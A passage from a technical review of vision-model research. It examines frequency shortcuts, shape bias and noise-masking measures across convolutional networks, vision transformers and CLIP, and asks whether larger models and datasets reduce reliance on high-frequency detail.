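Bai, Mei and colleagues; Wang, Bai and colleagues; Bhojanapalli and colleagues; and Pinto and colleagues measured robustness or the use of shape, texture and background, but none tested frequency bands separately. ImageNet-C can't replace such a test, because its score averages over corruptions that affect different bands. For example, blur removes high frequencies, while fog mainly changes low ones.

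The frequency comparison by Bai, Yuan and colleagues still has the best-matched training, but it does not include ConvNeXt or a ResNet with 16-pixel patches.

Shao, Shi and colleagues included ConvNeXt in their band-restricted attacks. Under the high-frequency attack, its accuracy was much closer to the ResNet's than to ViT-B's, so its transformer-like design did not give it a plain ViT's resistance. ConvNeXt uses 4-pixel patches, so this result is compatible with large patches being important. But MLP-Mixer lacked that resistance too, despite its 16-pixel patches, so large patches aren't enough on their own. Training also wasn't matched, because ViT-B had more pretraining data than ConvNeXt or MLP-Mixer.

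Very large filters make convolution more like self-attention, because each output can combine distant positions. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared RepLKNet, whose filters cover 31 by 31 positions, with BiT and ViT after pretraining on ImageNet-22K. RepLKNet's error on ImageNet-C was 36.5, against 45.5 for ViT-L and 58.3 for BiT. They list its frequency characteristics among the properties that distinguish it from typical convolutional networks. BiT's heat map was already close to ViT-L's, so convolutional networks evidently vary widely in their sensitivity to frequency.

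The networks built by Wang, Bai and colleagues would be ideal for testing directly whether 16-pixel patches cause the plain ViT's weakness on high-pass images. If the patches are the cause, adding them to a ResNet should lower its accuracy on those images, even with the same training.

### Frequency shortcuts in both architectures

Two studies led by Shunxin Wang looked for frequency shortcuts in both kinds of network. In the 2023 study, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They then computed a dominant frequency map for each class, keeping the top 5% of frequencies.

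With only the dominant frequencies of "zebra" left in the test images, ResNet-18 recognised 80% of the zebras and labelled 12% of the other images as zebras. With those of "container ship", it recognised 54% of the container ships and labelled 19% of the other images as container ships. ResNet-50 had a weaker shortcut for zebras (16% and 5%) but a stronger one for container ships (70% and 23%).

They then tested whether shortcuts transfer between architectures. They trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-10 and filtered its test images with maps from a ResNet-18 whose training included stylised images. The table shows the share of each class's images that the models recognised and, in brackets, the share of other images they mislabelled as that class.

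| Class whose frequencies remain | ResNet-18 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 98% (55%) | 82% (22%) |
| Container ship | 6% (6%) | 92% (25%) |

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues concluded that ViT-B can exploit ResNet-18's shortcuts. The Siamese cat result supports this, but the container ship result does not, because the ResNet could hardly recognise ships from those frequencies and so had no shortcut there to transfer.

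Averaged over all ten classes, ViT-B recognised 46% of the images when only the ResNet's dominant frequencies were kept, while the ResNet recognised 25%. ViT-B may just be more accurate when most of the spectrum is missing. A control that keeps a random 5% of the frequencies would help distinguish this explanation from a shortcut that both models share.

### The search on full ImageNet

The 2023 method removes frequencies one at a time, which would have taken almost a year for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) introduced a search that takes about nine days. The search divides the spectrum into large blocks, repeatedly picks 60% of them at random and measures each class's loss on images that contain only those frequencies. It then repeats this with smaller blocks inside the sets that gave the lowest loss. After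 six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶).

This search tests frequencies together, so it can find combinations that the older method misses. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, the older method's map for "airliner" was enough to recognise 8% of the airliners, while the new map was enough for 88%.

On full ImageNet, the researchers tested two ResNets, a ViT-B and CCT, a transformer that uses convolutions to make its tokens. They counted a class as a shortcut class if the model recognised more than a given share of its images from the class's selected frequencies. With that share set at 50%, the counts out of 1,000 classes were:

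| Model | 5% of frequencies kept | 22% of frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22 | 642 |
| ResNet-50 | 33 | 782 |
| ViT-B | 54 | 820 |
| CCT | 142 | 890 |

By this measure, both convolutional networks and transformers learn frequency shortcuts, and the transformers learn more of them. However, unlike in the 2023 study, frequencies can count as shortcuts without causing false positives. The count shows that the model can recognise a class from a few frequencies, but not that it would apply the same label to other objects. The 22% column also suggests that the count partly measures tolerance of filtering, because images at that stage look almost unchanged to a person.

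The effects on accuracy depended on whether the test images preserved texture. The models were more accurate on shortcut classes than on other classes when tested on ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNet-v2 (a newer test set collected in the same way) and ImageNet-C. Accuracy was similar for both groups on ImageNet-Sketch and lower for shortcut classes on ImageNet-R. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio explain that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which corrupted photographs largely keep but paintings and cartoons often lose. A model can therefore do well on an out-of-distribution test if its shortcut still works there.

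This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different classes. "Window screen", the only shortcut class for ResNet-18 at a 90% threshold, is defined largely by its texture. Such classes might be easy to recognise in photographs and hard in drawings for any model, even one that uses no shortcut.

CCT had the most shortcut classes, but it was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%), although the two models were almost equally accurate on clean images. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that CCT uses the shortcut frequencies while still using other features. If so, a model with many shortcut classes is not necessarily fragile.

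### Do the data drive the shortcuts?

The researchers infer from these results that shortcuts are "data-driven". The best evidence comes from synthetic experiments in the 2023 study. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues made four datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images, each with four classes. One class in each dataset contained frequencies from only one quarter of the spectrum, a different quarter in each dataset. ResNet-18 learned this class first in all four datasets, even when its frequencies were all in the highest band. AlexNet, VGG16 and a smaller ResNet, all convolutional networks, gave similar results. Since only the data had changed, the data must have determined which band the networks learned first.

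Changing natural training images had a similar effect. After training with stylised images, ResNet-18 recognised 6% of zebras from its dominant frequencies for that class, down from 80%. Its shortcut for Siamese cats became much less specific, with false positives rising from 4% to 55%. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) also reports that networks trained from scratch on low-pass images were more accurate on such images than networks with ordinary training. The ordinarily trained networks had therefore not made full use of the information in the low frequencies.

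Training data can favour shortcuts in any frequency band. The Siamese cat shortcut used relatively low frequencies, and Şirin and colleagues found low-frequency shortcuts in several architectures. So a model can have many frequency shortcuts without relying heavily on high frequencies.

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 learned different shortcuts from the same ten classes, so the data alone don't determine which clues a network uses. The differences between architectures on full ImageNet are harder to interpret, because the 2025 study used publicly released weights from different training recipes. The synthetic experiments controlled the training data but included only convolutional networks, so they don't show whether a ViT would learn a high-frequency class as readily as a ResNet.

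## Does a higher shape bias mean less reliance on high frequencies?

Many studies of large models report shape bias without testing any frequency band, so their results are evidence about high-frequency reliance only if the two are linked. A link is plausible because surface patterns such as fur or knitted wool contain a lot of fine detail, while a rough outline remains visible after a fair amount of blur. Experiments find only a loose link. Blurring an image raises a model's shape bias, but some of the models with the highest shape bias are also among the best at recognising high-pass images.

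### Shape bias and the noise band

Subramanian and colleagues used their noise test, critical band masking, to look for a link between shape bias and reliance on high frequencies. Their 14 human participants had a one-octave band, close to earlier measurements with stripes and letters. All 76 networks had wider bands, ranging from 2.30 octaves for ViT-B to 5.98 octaves for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training (training on attacked images). The ResNet-50's band covers most of the tested range, so noise at almost any frequency harmed its performance.

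Networks with narrower frequency bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Shape bias fell by about 0.22 for each extra octave of bandwidth, and bandwidth alone explained 29% of its variance. Adding centre frequency and peak noise sensitivity raised this to 51%. People fit the same trend, with the narrowest band and a shape bias of nearly 1.

This correlation is weak evidence about high frequencies specifically. A wide band extends towards both low and high frequencies, and Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as centred on low frequencies. The networks also differed in architecture, training data and training recipe, any of which could change both the band and the shape bias. Finally, masking measures sensitivity to noise, and Subramanian and colleagues note that masking and filtering give different results even for people.

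Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 0.53 for a ResNet-50 with the same strength of adversarial training as the network with the widest band, compared with 0.22 for a standard ResNet-50, so a network can have both a very wide band and a fairly high shape bias. But the width may be partly an artefact of the test. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on grey, low-contrast images, which makes their bands look wide under the test's fixed 50% threshold. When Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this in a test of 48 ResNet-50s, the adversarially trained networks clustered among those with the narrowest bands. Peak noise sensitivity was close to 1 for most of the 48, which they took as a sign that it doesn't capture real differences between networks.

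### Blurring the test images

An experiment can avoid these confounders by changing the images and keeping the model fixed. Wolff and colleagues did this with OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large image-text contrastive model trained on about two billion captioned pictures. They tested it on a benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures, such as noisy photographs, silhouettes, sketches and the cue-conflict images. The benchmark also includes answers from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The accuracy column in the table is the average over all 17 sets.

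| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| ViT-H-14, sharp images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| ViT-H-14, images shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| ViT-H-14, images blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Error consistency measures whether two observers get the same images wrong. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on many images by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

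κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model and a person each classify 70% of the images correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49% of the images and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 70%, then κ = 0.12/0.42 ≈ 0.29. If they agree on 74%, κ ≈ 0.38. The improvement from 0.28 to 0.37 therefore roughly corresponds to agreeing on four more images in every hundred. Because κ between people is only 0.43, blurring closed more than half of the gap to that level.

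Some of this improvement may come from accuracy alone. A model that is almost always right has an error consistency near zero, because it makes too few errors to overlap with human ones. Blurring reduced the model's accuracy to the human average, which makes high consistency easier to reach. But matching accuracy is not enough by itself. When Wolff and colleagues used high-pass filters, accuracy dropped drastically and error consistency was low. They also optimised a filter to match human answers as closely as possible, and the result was another low-pass filter, with a consistency of 0.38. They fitted and tested this filter on the same images, so the figure is probably a little too high.

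The blurring experiment is better evidence about frequency than a correlation across models, because the model's weights stayed the same. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that followed texture fell from 40% on sharp images to 4% on blurred ones. So most of the texture answers depended on detail that the blur had weakened or removed. Even after training on two billion images, this model still used fine detail when it was present. The detail also helped accuracy, which was six points lower on the blurred images.

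The detail that the blur removes isn't necessarily invisible to people. The blur removes most of the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where noise harmed people's performance most in the masking test. Viewing time could explain why removing a band people need makes a model more like them. People had unlimited time in the masking test, but only a fifth of a second in this benchmark. Wolff and colleagues argue that such short glimpses make the eye and early visual system act as a low-pass filter. They calculated that a blur about 2.5 pixels wide best matched this filter, and the same width gave the highest error consistency.

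Blurring also raised the shape bias of nearly every other model the researchers tested. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.8 with a blur of 3 pixels and no retraining. Among the OpenCLIP models, those with 14-pixel patches changed more than those with 32-pixel patches. The researchers suggest that smaller patches make a model favour fine texture, which would fit the patch-size effects Bhojanapalli and colleagues found.

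Shrinking a model's input images can raise its shape bias, as blurring them can. OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.91 when its images were shrunk to 64 pixels, the size Imagen receives. Small inputs may therefore explain some of Imagen's shape bias of 0.99, which earlier researchers had suggested might come from learning to generate images. Two models' scores are hard to compare if one of them receives less fine detail.

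### A score that can rise when recognition gets worse

Because shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue, it can rise while recognition gets worse. In the blurring experiment, shape bias kept rising with stronger blur even after error consistency had started to fall, so beyond that point a higher score no longer meant that the model behaved more like a person.

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS to measure separately how well models use shape and texture. It has 20 classes with 300 images each. People recognise ten of the classes mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the other ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. A shape image shows only the object's contours, in white on black. A texture image consists of rearranged pieces from inside the object, with no outline. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures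 correctly, compared with 78% and 42% on the cue-conflict images.

For each cue, the model ranks all the classes it knows, and the image scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so second place scores 1/2 and hundredth place scores 1/100. The model's sensitivity to that cue is the average of these scores. Sensitivity to one cue can change without affecting sensitivity to the other, which is not the case with shape bias.

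The next table compares four of their ResNet-50s, which differ only in training.

| Training | Shape bias (cue-conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Long recipe with mixed and partly erased images | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Strong adversarial training more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it worse at recognising shapes. The long recipe slightly lowered shape bias, even though it made the network much better at recognising shapes. Ranking these two networks by shape bias alone would therefore place the one that is worse at recognising shapes first. Shape bias and shape sensitivity rose together in only one case in the table, training with stylised images.

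The two benchmarks also disagree about some large models. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on the features of three OpenCLIP and three DINOv2 models. All six showed a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one, an OpenCLIP model, did on the cue-conflict images. In both families, more accurate models tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so better shape recognition did not come with worse texture recognition.

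The shape and texture images in REFINED-BIAS come from different classes, so a model could score better on one cue because it is better at recognizing those classes. REFINED-BIAS also doesn't measure reliance on high frequencies. A thin white line on black contains strong high frequencies, so a model could depend on fine detail and still have high shape sensitivity.

### A forced choice between cues

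In ordinary photographs, shape and texture usually point to the same class, and a good classifier can use both. A model that always classifies cue-conflict images by shape may still get a lot of help from texture when there is no conflict.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests how well models use shape without making them choose between shape and texture. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal, and a model scores on a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs. The detail inside the pieces is the same in both pictures, so a model that relied on that detail alone could not tell them apart. As a check, the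 researchers tested BagNets, convolutional networks that can only combine information within small regions, and they scored between 1% and 6%.

Among the 86 models tested, a ResNet-50 had an anagram score of 17% and a supervised ViT-B/16 scored 24%. A SigLIP model with the same architecture as the supervised ViT scored 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet (75% for SigLIP and 76% for the supervised model). DINOv2-B/14 scored 61%. The correlation between the anagram score and shape bias was 0.64, so each explains about 41% of the variance in the other. Training on stylised images and adversarial training both raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score. For adversarial training, this agrees with the REFINED-BIAS results.

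The anagram score also correlated more strongly with a measure from critical band masking (0.83) than shape bias did (0.55), but the direction of this relationship is unclear. A figure caption says the correlation with bandwidth is positive, which would mean that models with wider bands are better at anagrams, the opposite of what Subramanian and colleagues found for shape bias. But the text lists the measure among "favorable and human-like" qualities, so the researchers may have reversed the scale. A high anagram score shows that a model can use the arrangement of parts, but the model could still rely on fine detail in ordinary photographs.

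Another way to avoid the forced choice is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* does this with 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes, 20 human participants and a range of networks. Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling them. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

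| Observer | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when shuffling broke up the parts of objects than when smoothing removed their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept on the finer grid, using the same architecture. CLIP came closest to people in every column.

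These results dispute the texture-bias claim, but they don't show that the ResNet could work without high frequencies, because filtering out texture didn't remove all of them. The researchers found that a bilateral filter with almost the same settings leaves about half of the high-frequency energy in the image. Much of that energy is probably in the sharp edges that the filter is designed to keep.

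The shuffling results are more informative about frequency. Each square in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so any wave above 6 cycles per image still completes at least one cycle inside a square. Shuffling therefore keeps most of the fine detail, though it adds false edges where the squares meet. The standard ResNet lost 72% of its accuracy on these images, so fine detail alone was far from enough for it. CLIP lost only 24%, perhaps because it made better use of the detail inside each square or coped better with the false edges.

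### Shape bias and accuracy on filtered images

The most direct test is to measure shape bias and accuracy on filtered images in the same models. Gavrikov and Keuper did this with their 48 ResNet-50s, which they trained or collected. All were trained only on ImageNet, but they differed in augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning and other training choices. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the models' shape bias, low- and high-frequency bias, and critical band with their performance on many test sets.

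Shape bias and low-frequency bias had a rank correlation of 0.66, so networks that did better on low-pass images tended to choose shape more often. But there were large exceptions. A network trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81 and a low-frequency bias of 0.56, while the standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.21 but a higher low-frequency bias of 0.63. The stylised network could recognise some high-pass images, even though its training images had lost their usual textures. Adversarially trained networks could recognise almost nothing in high-pass images. Networks with a high shape bias can therefore differ in how much they use fine detail.

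None of the three biases explained the networks' performance across all the tests. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Networks with some high-frequency bias did better on everything except adversarial attacks, though even the best of them recognised only 9% of high-pass images on average. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that many correlations from earlier studies disappeared once they kept the architecture fixed. Architecture may also explain some of the link that Subramanian and colleagues found in their mixed set of networks.

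*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) provides similar data for a wider range of models, including large pretrained ones. The researchers tested 43 classifiers on 1,200 ImageNet photographs in 16 classes and averaged the accuracy each model kept over several filter strengths. The table shows five of the models.

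| Model | Shape bias (cue-conflict) | Accuracy kept, high-pass | Accuracy kept, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, an older convolutional network | 0.12 | 23% | 55% |
| SENet-154, a convolutional network with channel attention | 0.26 | 24% | 64% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.35 | 80% | 74% |
| EVA-02-L, a large vision transformer | 0.54 | 83% | 75% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.56 | 52% | 75% |

Models with a higher shape bias tend to do better on high-pass images, not worse as they should if a high shape bias meant little use of high frequencies. Across the 20 models in the paper's main results, the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy kept on high-pass images works out at 0.57, almost the same as for low-pass images (0.60). The most likely reason is that stronger models are better at both. EVA-02-L and CLIP ViT-B/32 have nearly the same shape bias and tolerance of blur, but EVA-02-L keeps far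 more of its accuracy on high-pass images.

High-pass accuracy shows that a model can use fine detail when nothing else is available. EVA-02-L may depend on fine detail less when the whole image is available, and its tolerance of blur gives some support for this. Its shape-bias score adds little to that evidence, which comes from the filtered images.

### What a shape-bias score can say about frequency

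If blurring the images changes a model's shape bias, the change is good evidence about its reliance on high frequencies, because it shows how many texture answers depended on the missing detail. Shape bias measured only on sharp images is much weaker evidence, because shape and texture both span many frequencies. A model could choose texture because of coarse blotches of colour, or shape because of fine edges.

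The score also can't show whether a model uses signals that people don't see. The benchmark includes only shapes and textures that people are supposed to recognise. Style transfer also redraws the whole picture, which probably destroys most of the faint marks the camera left in the original photograph. A model could have a perfect shape bias on these images and still use such marks in real photographs.

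## Do larger models and larger datasets reduce high-frequency reliance?

Models trained on larger datasets are generally more accurate on blurred and otherwise altered images. There is much less evidence that more data or more parameters make a model stop using fine detail. Most studies compare public models that differ in size, data, patch size and training recipe at once, and many measure shape bias or general robustness instead of reliance on high frequencies.

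The view that scale reduces high-frequency reliance appears in online discussions of AI alignment. In the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post about adversarial examples, one reader listed too much emphasis on high-frequency features among the signs that networks learn differently from people. Another replied that this "was found to not be true at scale" and seemed specific to convolutional networks. A further comment suggested that scale might not be the cause, because researchers had been deliberately changing architectures and training to make models more like people while also making them bigger.

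### The evidence for the optimistic view

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models with training sets of about a million to a billion images. They built the benchmark of 17 sets of altered pictures that Wolff and colleagues later used, and collected 85,120 answers from 90 people. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models on these pictures.

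| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 58.4% |
| BiT, ResNet-50 size | 14 million | 65.4% |
| BiT, ResNet-152 with four times the width | 14 million | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 with web photographs (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% |
| ViT-S | 1.3 million | 57.9% |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |

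Among the convolutional networks, data mattered more than size. Going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 added 2.5 points, while training a ResNet-50 on 940 million photographs added 11.8. Size mattered more for the vision transformers, where going from ViT-S to ViT-L added 12.7 points and the extra data added 2.7. But the two ViT-L models came from different public collections, so their training may have differed in other ways.

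Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 52 models, predicting accuracy from three yes-or-no properties: whether the training set was larger than ImageNet, whether the model was a transformer, and whether its training was self-supervised. A larger dataset had a clear effect (p = 5 × 10⁻⁹). Being a transformer had no clear effect on its own, but it changed how much a larger dataset helped. The regression did not include model size, so some of the apparent benefit of data may have come from the larger networks often trained on larger datasets.

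Only two of the 17 sets test frequency directly. People were more accurate than the models on low-pass images, as they were on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and cue-conflict images. On these five sets, convolutional networks trained on large datasets were considerably more accurate, and their errors were more like human errors. This is the study's best support for the optimistic view, because a model that depends less on fine detail should cope better without it.

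Models were more accurate than people on high-pass images, which may be partly due to the viewing conditions. Each image spanned only 3 degrees of the visual field, so its finest detail, at 112 cycles per image, was about 37 cycles per degree, far above the frequencies people see best. People also saw each image only briefly before a noise pattern replaced it.

CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder did fairly poorly on most kinds of altered picture, but not on high-pass images. Pretraining on 400 million varied pictures had therefore not removed the model's ability to use fine detail, though it may not have depended on that detail in ordinary photographs.

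### ViT-22B

The forum exchange also cites a shape-bias score of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters built at Google. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) pretrained it on about four billion images at 224 pixels. They then fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet, at 224, 384 and 560 pixels, and the 384-pixel version scored the 87%. People score 96%, and most earlier models scored between 20 and 30%.

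The paper gives little evidence that researchers designed ViT-22B to favour shape. Djolonga and colleagues changed the architecture to make training faster and more stable, and the only image augmentations they describe for pretraining are random crops and horizontal flips. Compared with a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet, ViT-22B has about 70 times as many parameters, but also 3,000 times as many training images, 30 times as many possible labels and slightly smaller patches, so we can't tell from the score which of these differences mattered.

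Shape bias is also weak evidence about frequency, because a model can choose shape when shape and texture conflict and still use fine markings to tell two species apart. ViT-22B seems to be good at using such detail. With linear probes trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs in 5,089 closely related categories, it did much better than smaller ViTs, especially with 224-pixel images. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* suggests that the model's many parameters help it extract detailed information.

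### Separating model size from data

The effects of model size and dataset size are easy to confuse, even within one paper. In a depth estimation test, Djolonga and colleagues attributed the advantage of their ViT-e model over ViT-L to its larger pretraining set. But ViT-e also has 3.9 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as ViT-L, so its size could have produced the same advantage. Their comparison of ViT-22B with ViT-e better isolates the effect of model size, because both models learned from the same data.

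In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) measured the shape bias of 83 CLIP models and 127 other classifiers on the cue-conflict images. The CLIP models tended to have a higher shape bias, whether their image encoder was a transformer or a convolutional network. But of two models trained on the same 80 million image-caption pairs, the larger ViT-L/14 scored 0.54, 0.09 below the smaller ViT-B/32. Tu and colleagues concluded that size alone doesn't explain CLIP's shape bias, and they suspect that learning to match images with text does.

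The two models also differ in patch size (14 pixels for ViT-L/14 and 32 for ViT-B/32), which could explain the reversal. Wolff and colleagues suggested that small patches favour fine texture. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.575 for a CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.473 for a ViT-B/16. These models have nearly the same number of parameters, yet their scores differ by about as much as those of ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/32.

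When patch size hardly varies, larger models have a higher shape bias. Tu and colleagues list several models pretrained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and fine-tuned on ImageNet at 224 pixels. From smallest to largest, ViT-B/16 scored 0.43, ViT-L/14 scored 0.47 and ViT-H/14 scored 0.51. The comparison on 80 million pairs is therefore a good reason not to assume that bigger models have a higher shape bias, but it doesn't show that extra parameters lower it.

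With the training set held constant, the evidence on whether larger models rely less on frequency shortcuts is similarly mixed. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio trained ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-10. All learned shortcuts for "airplane" and "bird", though the shortcuts were weaker in ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. On full ImageNet, however, ResNet-50 learned shortcuts for more classes than ResNet-18 did.

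Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models for biases that people can see, using pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and misleading objects nearby. Each model's accuracy on its worst combination of car, background and object had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the size of the training set but only 0.05 with the number of parameters. Among models that differed only in the size of the image encoder, larger encoders scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the car test. The results varied widely, with almost equal numbers of gains and losses. A background is a very different cue from fine detail, so these results are weak evidence about high-frequency reliance, but they show why parameters and data need separate tests.

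### Fine-tuning and input resolution

A model's shape bias can still change after large-scale pretraining. In their extended study, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet in several ways, including ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict class labels, and contrastive fine-tuning, which keeps CLIP's original task of matching images with text.

| CLIP model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Contrastive fine-tuning |
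|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 0.575 | 0.401 | 0.561 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.448 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1.3 million photographs undid much of what pretraining had produced. The photographs were probably not the main cause, because contrastive fine-tuning on the same photographs barely changed the score. Knowing a model's pretraining data is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave after being adapted to a task.

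Input resolution matters too. In all seven pairs that Tu and colleagues compared, the CLIP model fine-tuned on larger images had a lower shape bias. ViT-B/32, for example, scored 0.45 with 224-pixel images and 0.33 with 384-pixel images, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 83% to 85%. An image 384 pixels wide can hold frequencies up to 192 cycles per image, compared with 112 at 224 pixels, so shape bias plausibly fell because the models used the extra detail. But higher resolution also gives the transformer more tokens, which could have changed its behaviour in other ways.

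ViT-22B's shape-bias score of 87% is more impressive given these results, because the model had undergone ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet at a higher resolution than in pretraining. Both fine-tuning and raising the resolution lowered the scores of CLIP models.

### Direct frequency tests of large models

Two studies from 2024 examined frequency in large collections of models. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, tested more than 150. They used attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer, and took the Fourier transform of each heat map. If E(f) is the share of the map's energy at frequency f, their score is the average frequency, weighted by energy:

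Λ = Σ f · E(f)

A map with half its energy at 4 cycles per image and half at 40 would score 22. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, and transformers scored slightly lower than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on low frequencies.

That conclusion may go too far, because a heat map shows where the important pixels are, not what pattern they form. A model that recognises a cat by its fur could produce a smooth, low-frequency blob covering the whole animal. The common way of drawing these maps makes this worse by discarding the sign of each gradient value. Gradients of 1, −1, 1, −1 across four pixels show sensitivity to the finest possible pattern. Without their signs they become 1, 1, 1, 1, which has zero frequency.

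The other part of the study concerns phase, the position of each wave's peaks and troughs. Garity and colleagues combined the wave strengths of one photograph with the phases of another and recorded how often a model's label matched the photograph that supplied the phases. People mostly recognise that photograph, because phase determines where edges line up. More accurate models followed phase more often, but even the best reached only about half of human performance. The experiment mixed phases across the whole spectrum, so it can't show whether the models used coarse or fine edges. Both parts of the study also relate frequency to accuracy, which a better training recipe can improve without a larger model or more data.

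Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *VFA*, applied critical band masking, the noise test by Subramanian and colleagues, to more than 1,200 models. Bandwidth, the range of frequencies where noise harms a model, tended to shrink as the number of parameters grew. Extrapolating this trend, they predicted that a model with about 31 billion parameters would match the one-octave human band. Models trained on ImageNet-22K also had narrower bands than models not trained on it.

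Their table of individual models gives reason to doubt the prediction. All the models below are ViT-L transformers whose image encoders have about 300 million parameters each. BEiT learns by predicting the content of hidden patches, and BEiT-v2 does the same with targets based on CLIP.

| Observer | Bandwidth (octaves) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Original ViT-L/16 | 3.5 | 0.54 |
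| BEiT | 2.6 | 0.44 |
| BEiT-v2 | 2.1 | 0.54 |
| BEiT-v2 with ImageNet-22K | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| The same, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| The same, fine-tuned on part of ImageNet-22K, then ImageNet | 2.5 | 0.51 |

Among models of almost the same size, bandwidth ranges from 3.8 octaves to 0.8. One of these models has a narrower band than people do, with about a hundredth of the predicted 31 billion parameters. Training clearly has a large effect, but this comparison doesn't isolate the amount of data. ImageNet-22K has about 11 times as many images as the usual ImageNet but also about 22 times as many classes, so finer labels could be responsible.

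Accuracy could also explain part of the trend with size. The test's fixed 50% threshold makes bands look wider for less accurate models. Larger models are usually more accurate, so their bands could look narrower even if they used frequencies in the same way as smaller models.

Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues also report the width of the band but not its position. A model with a narrow band at 80 cycles per image would look human-like on this measure, even though it is most sensitive to detail well above the human band. A narrow band also shows only that a model resists noise. The model may still use the image's own detail, as ViT-H-14 did in the blurring experiment by Wolff and colleagues despite its large training set.

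### One model over the course of training

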